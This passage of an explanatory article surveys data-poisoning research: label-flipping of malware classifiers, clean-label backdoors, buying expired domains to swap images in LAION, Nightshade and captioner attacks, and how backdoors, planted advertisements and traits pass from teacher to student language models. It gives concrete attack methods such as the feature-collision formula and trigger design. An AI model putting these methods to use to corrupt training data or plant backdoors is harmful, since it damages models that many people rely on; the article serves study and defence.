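Yang and colleagues studied what happens when the labels do flip. They ran 13 antivirus engines on their own computer and labelled a file harmless only if all 13 passed it. They then altered the 60 files until the combined label was wrong for all of them. For each file, they added 5 to 100 near-identical altered copies to a collection of about 241,000 programs and trained eight malware classifiers on it. They counted the attack as a success if a classifier misjudged the original, unaltered file.

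With 100 copies of each file, the classifiers let through an average of 96.7% of the 30 malicious programs and blocked 87.5% of the 30 harmless ones. On ordinary test files, their average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell only slightly, from 97.43% to 97.37%.

Yang and colleagues put the poisoning rate at 0.06% per target, but attacking all 60 targets together took 3.7% of the training data. The smaller figure still applies to an attacker with a single target. In separate tests on the WannaCry ransomware and one of Kaspersky's antivirus programs, 100 copies of either file were enough to make all eight classifiers misjudge it.

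Six defences reduced the attack's average success rate across both directions only from 92.1% to between 82% and 87%. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting how many near-identical files a training set can contain, and their results suggest that this would help. With five copies of each target instead of 100, though, the classifiers still let through 54.2% of the malware and blocked 58.3% of the harmless programs. The 13 antivirus engines continued to recognise the original malware, so a product that combined one of them with a poisoned classifier could still have caught it.

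An attacker can also use a clean-label backdoor to get malware past a classifier. The attacker adds a mark to harmless files, which antivirus engines correctly label as harmless, and later puts the same mark on malware.

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested this on 64-bit Windows programs from the EMBER2024 collection, poisoning 1% of the data. When they marked randomly chosen harmless files, the backdoor let through at most about 17% of the marked malware that a clean classifier would have caught. When they marked harmless files that resembled malware, the most effective marks let through 99%. They edited lists of features and didn't build working programs, so they haven't shown that marked malware would still run.

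The most effective marks used rare values, which also made them conspicuous. In the older EMBER collection, a filter that looks for unusual examples caught nearly all the files marked this way. With a less conspicuous mark, the poisoned model missed 93.7% of the marked malware in that collection, and the filter caught only 6.3% of the poisoned files.

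## Images paired with the wrong words

Many image models learn from text that website owners wrote for their visitors. The text attached to a picture on a web page becomes its caption in the training data, and the caption acts as a label. A model learns the same mistake from a photograph of a dog captioned "cow" as from one filed under "cow" in the company's collection.

An image-text model such as CLIP turns every picture and every caption into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a matching picture and caption more similar, and the lists for mismatched ones less similar. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with the name of each class and picks the closest. Most image generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from pictures with the caption as a guide, until they can start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits the words.

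### A new picture at an old address

Collections such as LAION-400M list a caption next to each picture's web address. Suppose an entry from 2021 pairs an address on a farm's website with "a brown cow". The farm closes and its domain name expires. Someone buys the name and puts a photograph of a dog at the same address. Anyone who downloads the collection's pictures after that gets a dog captioned "a brown cow", while earlier copies still have the cow.

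Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues called this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). The attacker can't edit the captions, but can search the public list for useful ones and buy the domains that hosted their images. About $60 a year would have bought the 0.01% mentioned in the first section. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M (about 200,000 pictures) and 0.10% of COYO-700M (about 750,000). COYO-700M was already that exposed on the day of its release, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

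An attack like this only affects people who download the pictures after the swap. To see whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten collections and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month.

They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten words, such as "apple". For each word, they found 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains for sale, and replaced them all with copies of a single unrelated picture. A CLIP model trained on the altered data gave the unrelated picture the chosen label in six of the ten cases. Each attack changed 0.00025% of the collection, and the domains for all ten would have cost no more than $1,000. In a second test, they put harmless pictures into entries that LAION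 had marked as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then flagged nine out of ten of the harmless pictures.

The apple attack made the model misname one particular picture, and the model would still have recognised most apples. The success rate is also rough, because it is based on only ten words and one training run. But the attacker needed no access to the captions, the model or the company.

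Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the method. In an older collection of 3.3 million pictures, the one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures no longer closely matched the originals nine months after release. The researchers checked a few thousand of the domains involved and none looked malicious. Because so many pictures change for innocent reasons, a deliberate swap would be hard to spot. However, six collections have since published fingerprints of their pictures that let a downloader reject altered ones.

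### Captions written by a model

Image generators have largely stopped relying on web captions. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, surveyed 13 generators, ten of which had public documentation about their training data. In 2023 OpenAI reported that DALL-E 3 improved when another model wrote the captions. Since then, every documented generator in the 2025 survey has used model-written captions. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a 2026 survey, describes web captions as short and noisy, and rewriting them as the industry standard.

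The pictures still come from the web. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) takes some of its pictures from LAION and has a model describe each one in about 200 tokens. *i1* (2026) describes an open generator trained on several captions per picture. Each picture is cropped and resized before captioning, which makes captioning faster. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes rewriting captions in Chinese and English and discarding pairs in which the picture and caption match badly.

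Replacing web captions with ones written by a captioning model defeats the simplest attacks. If someone captions a picture of a dog "cow", or replaces the picture at a cow image's web address with one of a dog, the captioning model writes "dog". A model trained on the original web captions is still exposed. To attack a model trained on the new captions, someone has to change the picture in a way that affects a model but that a person won't notice.

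### A dog with a cow's features

Clean-label poisoning does this. The altered picture still looks like a dog to the worker who labels it, but its features inside the network resemble a cow's. Shafahi and colleagues gave a formula for making one:

*p* = the picture *x* that minimises ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *b* is an ordinary dog picture, and *t* is the particular cow picture that the attacker wants the model to call a dog. The function *f* gives the features that the network computes just before its final decision. The first term is small when the new picture's features are close to the cow's, the second is small when its pixels are close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between them. A program starts from the dog picture and repeats two steps. It adjusts the pixels to bring the features closer to the cow's, then moves them part of the way back toward the dog picture's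 pixels.

An unpoisoned model would classify the finished picture as a cow. Because the picture is labelled "dog", the company's training program moves the decision boundary to put the picture's features on the dog side. The unaltered picture of the real cow has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. For example, a feature might be a weighted sum of 784 pixel brightness values between 0 and 1, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1. Changing each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the sum would raise the feature by about 1.57. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only 0.06, because most would cancel out.

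Shafahi and colleagues tried the method on a network that distinguished dogs from fish. The network was already trained, and they retrained only its last layer, on 900 pictures of each animal plus one poisoned picture. They ran this test 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the network misidentified every target. Its accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They point out that this setting was unusually easy to attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison.

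When the researchers retrained a whole network, one poisoned picture no longer worked. The earlier layers changed during training, which moved the picture's features back among those of its own class. They then used about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint overlay of the target, and succeeded in up to 60% of trials.

The attacker also has to know *f*, which is realistic when a company builds on a public network. A different network computes different features, so *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) matched the target's features in several networks at once. *Shadowcast* later extended the idea to models that describe pictures in words. It reports that as few as 50 poisoned pictures could mislead such models, for instance into presenting junk food as healthy, and that the same pictures worked on models of different designs. A company that used a poisoned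 model to write captions would get wrong labels for ordinary pictures.

### Nightshade

Nightshade is a program that lets artists poison their own work before posting it. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a last defence against companies that collect pictures even when the owner has asked them not to.

The program alters a picture of a dog so that the features a generator extracts from it resemble those of something else, such as a cat. People still see a dog, and a captioning model still labels the picture "dog". The attack depends on this accurate caption, which pairs the word "dog" with cat-like features. A generator that trains on enough of these pairs learns to draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

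Earlier research suggested that an attacker would need to poison close to 20% of a training set, which is impractical when the set holds hundreds of millions of pictures. Shan and colleagues noticed that an attacker who targets one word has to outweigh only the pictures labelled with that word. Even a common subject like dogs accounts for only about 0.1% of the data. They needed 500 to 1,000 plainly mislabelled pictures to change what a generator drew for one subject, but only about 100 Nightshade pictures. Fifty Nightshade pictures were enough to make a generator draw cows when asked for cars.

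These counts depend on how many clean pictures of the subject the model is trained on. The larger generators were already trained, and the researchers trained them further on 100,000 clean pictures plus the poison. At 0.1%, about 100 of the clean pictures would involve dogs, roughly as many as the poisoned dog pictures. A company that trained from scratch on 400 million pictures would have about 400,000 dog pictures, and the experiments don't show how many Nightshade pictures it would take to overcome those.

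The damage spread to related words. A generator poisoned on the word "dog" also produced worse images of puppies, huskies and wolves, though the effect was weaker for less closely related subjects. Rewording a request is therefore less likely to avoid the attack. Poisoning many subjects at once made the generator's images worse in general.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on Nightshade, expect the alteration to have little effect on other models because it is designed around one generator's features. Shan and colleagues had reported success across different generators, so the size of this limitation is uncertain. The limitation matters most for companies that keep their models secret.

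### Fooling the captioning model

Wu and colleagues therefore attacked the captioning model instead. Their method uses the same idea as the formula above, but with the captioning model's features in place of the generator's, and it changes each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. An altered photo of a sunflower still looks like a sunflower to a person, but the captioning model describes a cow, so the generator receives a picture of a sunflower labelled "cow".

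| Attack | What a person sees | Caption the model writes | What the generator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| False web caption, "cow" | dog | "dog" | nothing wrong |
| Dog swapped into a cow's address | dog | "dog" | nothing wrong |
| Nightshade | dog | "dog" | "dog" means cat |
| Fooled captioning model | sunflower | "cow" | "cow" means sunflower |

Three public captioning models gave the attacker's caption to 71–73% of altered pictures from LAION and 89–93% of those from a collection of detailed photographs. When Wu and colleagues trained three generators on the resulting pairs, 94–99% of the pictures generated for a poisoned word did not show the right thing. An unpoisoned generator failed about 9% of the time.

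They poisoned 25 words at once with 125 pictures each, which made up a quarter of the 12,500-picture training set. That is far more than an outsider could expect to achieve. Two other results are more worrying. One of the generators failed more than 60% of the time with only 25 poisoned pictures per word. Another generator, trained from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, 2.5% of them poisoned, failed 97% of the time, though they had the resources for only one such run.

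The attack also succeeded more than 73% of the time on commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, whose internal workings the researchers couldn't see. Simple changes to the pictures before captioning removed most of the effect, until the researchers designed their alterations to survive those changes. A stronger cleaning method still worked, but it made the captions worse for every picture, including the clean ones.

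### Finding and removing the alterations

Anyone can download Nightshade, including the people it is meant to stop. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such tools to make poisoned pictures and trained a program to recognise the alterations. The program detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It can also estimate the alteration and remove it, which the University of Cambridge says restores the picture to its unprotected form.

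If a company detects a Nightshade picture and throws it away, it has done what the artist asked, and Shan and colleagues count this as a success. If the company instead removes the poison and trains on the picture, the artist has gained nothing.

Removing protective alterations may not need a special program. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise this image". This removed the alterations in tests of six protection schemes, and it worked better than LightShed against Mist, a tool that protects artists' styles. Nightshade was not one of the six, so the result only suggests that it would fail in the same way.

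Pleimling and colleagues also found that more capable editing models removed more of the protection, and they failed to design alterations that would survive the editing. This is a serious problem for artists because once a picture is online, they can't strengthen the copies that other people have saved, while the tools for cleaning those copies keep improving. Cleaning every picture would take computing time, but companies already run a large model over every picture to write the captions.

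Shan and colleagues tested research models and openly released ones, as did Wu and colleagues. Neither group measured the effect on a company's own training run, so their results don't show whether Nightshade has damaged any commercial generator. *Light in the darkness* (Research in Germany, 2025) reports that people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, more than 8.8 million times. That figure indicates how many people want protection, but not how many altered pictures reached a training set or got through the filters there.

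### Self-defence, protest and bystanders

Artists have a fairly strong case for using Nightshade in self-defence, partly because they have few alternatives. Copyright protects a particular painting but not its style, according to Research in Germany. A request not to collect pictures works only if companies honour it. Nightshade also alters only the artist's own work, and it doesn't harm companies that leave that work alone.

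Others defend poisoning as protest. An article from The Conversation, republished by Stuff as *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026), compares it with older forms of sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. The comparison is reasonable, but the article overstates what poisoning can do. It says that 250 documents could compromise models of any size, but in the experiment described earlier, the documents only made models produce nonsense after a certain phrase. It also says that companies can't train on pictures treated with Glaze or Nightshade, which LightShed had already disproved.

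Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reported in January on Poison Fountain, a campaign that goes further than self-defence. Its organisers, who reportedly work in the AI industry, offer faulty code for data-collecting programs to pick up. According to Futurism, they argue that regulation alone can't be the answer because AI is already so widely available. Futurism doubts that many people will join in or that companies will have much trouble filtering out the code.

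TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues against poisoning. It says that large AI companies filter their data and are hard to poison, so the harm may fall on hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose systems often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. For example, a poisoned medical assistant could give bad advice about one condition and good advice about all the others.

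A Nightshade painting seems unlikely to cause that, because hospitals don't usually train diagnostic systems on art from the web. The computer scientist Alina Oprea said in The Economist's *It doesn’t take much to make machine-learning algorithms go awry* (2023) that people usually select and label the data for safety-critical systems by hand, and would notice poison there. The mislabelled X-rays described earlier suggest that she was too confident people would notice, but an attacker would still need access to the collection. Faulty code is a greater danger to bystanders, since a model trained on it could repeat the fault in software that anyone might use.

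Poisoned pictures are more likely to harm people close to the intended target. Nightshade changes the image generator for everyone who uses it, so someone who has never imitated an artist may ask for a dog and get a cat. Small developers may also suffer more than large ones, because they train on the same public pictures but have fewer resources to check them.

The law on data poisoning is unsettled. Gadget Review's *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* says that the EU's AI Act requires companies to guard against poisoning but gives little protection to people who poison data, and that American and British computer-fraud laws could in theory apply to them. An artist who alters their own pictures and posts them on their own website seems at much less risk of such a charge than someone who buys an expired domain to change what other people download.

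## What a model inherits from the model that taught it

In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, set its own scanner to flag ten of them as malware, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files too, according to *On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist. A German computer magazine had tried the same thing earlier with a single harmless file, and after some months more than 20 scanners flagged it.

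Companies had a reason to copy one another's detections, because magazines ranked scanners on huge collections of files that nobody had fully checked. A scanner could lose marks for correctly passing a harmless file that its rivals flagged. But not all of these antivirus scanners were learning systems, and a company could copy a detection without training anything. Kaspersky also thought that aggressive heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files) probably caused some of the detections. The ten files that Kaspersky didn't flag could have shown how often that happened, but Securelist gives no result for them.

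In 2015 Reuters reported claims by former employees that Kaspersky had tricked competitors into flagging harmless files. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied this and called the 2010 test a one-time experiment. It also said that in 2012 an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, causing false detections at several companies, including Kaspersky.

### Models that learn from models

AI developers now copy other systems' answers deliberately and on a much larger scale. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes several methods. Google trained its Gemma 3 models partly on the outputs of a larger model. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its R1 model write out its reasoning, then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the text.

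In a newer method, a developer makes several copies of one model, trains each on a different skill, such as mathematics or programming, and then trains a single student to imitate them all. DeepSeek-V4 was trained this way, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialist teachers.

Developers also train their models on the outputs of competitors' models, a practice called distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs*, found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one case, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.

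Some of this learning is unplanned. Models train on text from the internet, which increasingly contains other models' writing (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026, *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*).

### Answers and probabilities

A student can learn from its teacher's final answers or from the probabilities behind them. Suppose a teacher looks at a greyhound and gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cow" 0.1. If the company stores only the answer, the student's label is "dog". If it stores the probabilities, the student's loss becomes

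loss = −0.9 ln *p*_dog − 0.1 ln *p*_cow

The training loss is lowest when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher, so the student learns the teacher's uncertainty as well as its answers.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then chooses one. The chosen tokens make up its answer. Anyone who can use a chatbot can collect its answers, but collecting the full probabilities usually requires access to the model itself.

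Storing the teacher's probabilities, rather than only its top answer, matters most for errors that rarely change the top answer. Suppose poisoning has raised the teacher's probability of "cow" for greyhounds from 10% to 11%. The most likely answer is still "dog", so a company that stores only the top answer has no record of the change, even though the probabilities for a single picture would show it.

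Language models often pick their answers at random according to the probabilities. The trace then appears only as a slightly higher share of "cow" answers. In a sample of *n* greyhounds, chance typically shifts that share by about √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*). The company needs 3,600 greyhounds for the one-point change to be twice as large as this variation, and four times as many for a change half as large.

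### An advertisement that spread

Some errors are visible in the teacher's answers. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, studied the case of a dishonest contractor who slips advertisements into a teacher's training data. As the teacher, they trained Google's Gemma2-9B on 10,000 examples of 20 tasks. In 25 of these, a summary of a product review recommended an invented company called Gibble. The teacher then wrote 5,000 answers for ten other tasks, including review summaries, and they trained the smaller Gemma2-2B on those answers.

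The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of new review summaries, and the student did so in 76.9%. Neither mentioned it in other tasks, and both scored about as well as unpoisoned models on a standard knowledge test.

The rates varied by 9.8 and 7.2 percentage points over three runs, so chance alone could explain this particular gap. But the increase is probably real, because the student also had the higher rate when Chaudhari and colleagues tried other pairs of models and five other kinds of bias. For example, the share of programs that imported an unverified software library rose from 58.0% for the teacher to 77.0% for the student.

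One likely reason is that the teacher produced far more poisoned examples than the attacker did. The student's training data included 500 review summaries. If 69.4% of them contained the advertisement, about 347 examples were poisoned, or 7% of all the student's training data. The attacker had poisoned only 0.25% of the teacher's training data.

In another version of the attack, the researchers spread 50 poisoned examples over all the student's tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the advertisement appeared in 5.6% of the teacher's answers and 33.4% of the student's, six times as many. With Alibaba's Qwen2-14B as the teacher and Gemma2-2B as the student, the rates were 1.6% for the teacher and 46.8% for the student, a 29-fold difference.

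These ratios are large mainly because the teachers' rates were low. If the test had 500 answers, 1.6% is eight advertisements. On tasks the student had trained on, the rate rose only from 69.2% for the Gemma teacher to 73.6% for the student. Still, a rise of 45 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks is serious. Only 50 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples contained an advertisement, while probably more than two thirds of the student's did. The student may simply have learned that answers usually include an advertisement.

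Training on probabilities instead of answers raised the student's rates by at most about 4 percentage points, because the advertisement was already common in the answers.

### Backdoors that stay behind

A backdoor produces an error only when its trigger is present, so it may never show up in the teacher's answers. Suppose the company's teacher calls a dog a cow only if the picture contains a white square. If none of the 10,000 farm photographs contains a white square, the teacher labels them as an unpoisoned model would. A student trained on those answers gets no examples that link the square with cows.

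De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six existing backdoors in Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Each backdoor made the model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. With the trigger, these backdoored teacher models gave harmful answers to between 10.3% and 93.3% of requests. The researchers then trained clean student models on the teachers' probabilities for a common set of ordinary instructions.

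Every student stayed below 6%. The most effective backdoor fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. For three of the six, the trigger made the student no more likely to give a harmful answer, and for the others it raised the rate by at most 3 percentage points. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the triggers occurred in the instructions. However, they showed that an attacker can make a backdoor pass to students by designing its trigger with distillation in mind.

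Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, directly compared answers with probabilities. Their teacher models refused almost every request that contained a trigger. The researchers trained student models on 3,000 examples from each teacher, either ordinary answers or lists of numbers.

Students trained on their teachers' answers refused an average of 1.72% of requests with a trigger, slightly below the 2.19% for the original models. Students trained on their teachers' probabilities refused an average of 20.47%, and one, whose teacher had a trigger designed to pass through distillation, refused 85.5%. With three ordinary triggers, the same type of student still refused 41.5% to 46.0% of requests after training on probabilities for ordinary text.

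These last figures are much higher than De Muri and colleagues' results, although both groups trained students on probabilities. Part of the difference may come from the behaviours being taught, since chatbots already refuse requests, whereas answering a harmful one goes against their earlier training. Most of Mansurov and colleagues' results also come from single runs. No student repeated the teacher's refusal sentence word for word, so the researchers used another language model to count reworded refusals. Its classifications matched human judgements on 98% of a sample of 50.

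### Why a backdoor can pass in one experiment and not another

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues found in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that a backdoor can pass from a teacher model to a student through the teacher's answers alone. Their teacher replied in French when a request contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and trained students on its answers, which contained no names and no French.

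Students trained on the teacher's probabilities replied in French to an average of 23.5% of requests with a woman's name, and to none with a man's name or no name. They also replied in French to 20.2% of requests with women's names that the teacher hadn't trained on. A student trained only on answers ended at 8.5%, down from 17.0% earlier in training.

| Experiment | Student trained on | Training examples | Requests with a trigger that activated the backdoor |
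|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | answers | 3,000 | 0% to 5.5% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | probabilities | 3,000 | 2.0% to 85.5% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | answers | 4.5 million | 8.5% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | probabilities | 90,000 | 23.5% |

The amount of data probably explains much of the conflict. Dubiński and colleagues used 1,500 times as many answers as Mansurov and colleagues, and their student first replied in French only after about 3.4 million training examples. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that sampled answers did not transmit the backdoor at all in their experiment. Their result is consistent with a trace so faint that a student would need millions of answers to learn it, because such a trace would be undetectable in 3,000.

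Dubiński and colleagues also used a larger model and a different behaviour. For the students trained on probabilities, they kept only the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher. They created the backdoor differently in the two teachers, so the table doesn't cleanly measure how much more efficient probabilities are. Even among the three students trained on probabilities in the same way, results ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

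A company that distils a model it doesn't fully trust is safer training on a modest number of the model's answers than on its probabilities, at least against a backdoor with a rare trigger. This gives little protection against something like the Gibble advertisement, which appears in the answers themselves.

### Traits passed through lists of numbers

The French backdoor is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that broke a strict format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

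*Nature* published the study in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. The figure was 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

Traits also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that gave harmful answers began to give harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues read many of the training examples and had language models search them, but neither method reliably revealed the trait.

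Subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model, the trained model that developers adapt into more specialised ones. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then used its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions to train another copy. The copy's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. When they trained NVIDIA's Nemotron on the Qwen model's answers, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. The Gibble advertisement could pass between different model families because it was written in plain words that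 any model could learn.

This limit should largely protect a developer that trains on a competitor's chatbot from subliminal learning, but it doesn't protect one that combines specialist models, because Hugging Face reports that those teachers usually come from the same base model as the student. How much would pass in practice is unknown, partly because the student in those systems usually writes the text and the teachers score each token, unlike in the experiments. Dubiński and colleagues also say they haven't established how much their results matter for commercial training.

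### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also showed subliminal learning in a small image classifier, where it is easier to study. Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network had 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The three spare outputs changed as well, because all 13 depend on the same earlier layers.

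Each student started with the same weights as the untrained teacher. It was trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, never on digits or digit labels. The students still recognised an average of 55.3% of real handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual results ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%.

A much smaller model shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies its input *x* by an adjustable weight *a*, then computes two outputs from the result:

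digit output = 2*ax*,  spare output = 3*ax*

The teacher and student both start with *a* = 1. Training on digits raises the teacher's *a* to 1.2, so for *x* = 1 its spare output rises from 3 to 3.6. The student then learns to produce 3.6 on its own spare output, which requires its *a* to rise to 1.2 too. This raises its digit output from 2 to 2.4, the same as the teacher's.

If the student had started with −3 instead of 3, it would have to lower *a* to −1.2 to produce 3.6, and its digit output would fall to −2.4. It would match the spare output perfectly but get worse at digits. In a real network with thousands of weights, a student with a different start is more likely to change its digit outputs haphazardly than to move them in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

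Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single small training step. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights since the shared start, and let *J* be a table showing how much each output the student is trained on changes when each weight changes. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. With a squared-error loss, a step of size η changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

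Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's direction, whatever the input is. If the two models start with different weights, their outputs already differ for other reasons, so the argument fails.

The proof doesn't cover the many steps of real training, so Kitkana and Arora compared each of the student's steps with the direction that would most improve its digit recognition. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity averaged only 0.0075. But it was positive on 78% of the steps, and the small gains accumulated over about 300 steps.

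When the researchers removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the spare outputs about as well as before. This is strong evidence that the tiny overlap caused the learning. Keeping the student close to its original outputs early in training, which had reduced subliminal learning in small language models, lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why noise works better than ordinary pictures. Noise affects every part of the shared layers, while pictures of one kind may leave the parts that matter for digits unused. The analysis also implies that more spare outputs transfer more of the teacher's skill, because each one reveals a different combination of the shared features. Its strongest guarantee, like the earlier proof, applies only to a single step.

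### What a language model picks up

Language models are harder to explain, because their training data contain text rather than noise, and the numbers in that text could have some hidden meaning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns a single steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's answers towards some topic or style when added to its internal calculations.

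They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's calculations in a consistent direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's calculations in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.

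This account helps explain why the two models must share a base. The direction that makes a model mention cats may also make certain numbers slightly more likely, through accidental connections inside the model. A copy trained on those numbers can reproduce them by moving in the same direction, which also makes it mention cats. A model with a different base has different accidental connections. The account also helps explain why some traits don't pass to the student. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to one model didn't make it favour those animals, and its students didn't learn to favour them either.

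Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested the idea of accidental connections by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. If the numbers carried real meaning, such as nines for a cat's nine lives, the noise should have made the change smaller.

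However, Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. Their students resembled a steering vector when they had used one to create the teacher's preference, but not when they had used a written instruction. The two groups calculated their vectors differently, one by adding and removing the instruction and the other by asking about different animals. That may explain some of the disagreement, but Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on numbers from an instructed teacher.

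Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that one vector can't explain everything the student learned. Their best steering vector raised accuracy at counting letters to 48.8%, below the student's 59.8%. When the count was higher than any in the teacher's training data, the steered model got no answers right, while the student got 11.1% right.

A student may also inherit something less specific than a preference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that had been told either to love cats or to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had apparently learned the topic of cats but not the attitude. The attitude did matter with the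 colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of their answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

The effect also carried over to pictures. When Amjith and colleagues used the students to interpret requests for an image generator, the generator drew cats more often, although the students had trained only on numbers. Colours and artistic styles hardly carried over.

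Subliminal learning is still hard to predict. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the same topic can pass strongly in one training run and weakly or not at all in another, even with a method designed to strengthen the effect. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning worked in their language models only when they trained a small set of added weights, not when they retrained the whole model. A company that finds no inherited trait in one student therefore can't assume that the next student from the same teacher will have none.

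## When inherited errors grow, and when they fade

Suppose the company's poisoned classifier labels the pictures for a second model, the second labels pictures for a third, and so on. It is easy to imagine the error spreading until every model calls every dog a cow. The argument for such a cascade has four premises:

1. The model's outputs contain its error.
2. The next model learns the error from those outputs.
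3. No outside data corrects it.
4. With each generation, the error fills a larger share of the training data.

The first three premises imply only that the error survives. It grows only if its share of the data also increases, which requires a separate cause. The argument can also fail at the start, because a backdoor may leave no trace in the outputs if its trigger never appears.

### Copied, erased or completed

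Suppose dogs and cows are easy to tell apart, so the classes have no overlap that could shift the boundary between them. The company has 1,000 dog pictures, and 200 of them, picked at random, are labelled "cow". Nothing distinguishes these 200 from the other dogs, so an ideal learner gives every dog a 20% probability of being a cow. The error rate in the labels for new pictures then depends on how the company turns that probability into a label.

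If each label is drawn at random from the model's probabilities, about 20% of the new dogs get the label "cow". The next model learns the same error rate, so the error neither grows nor fades.

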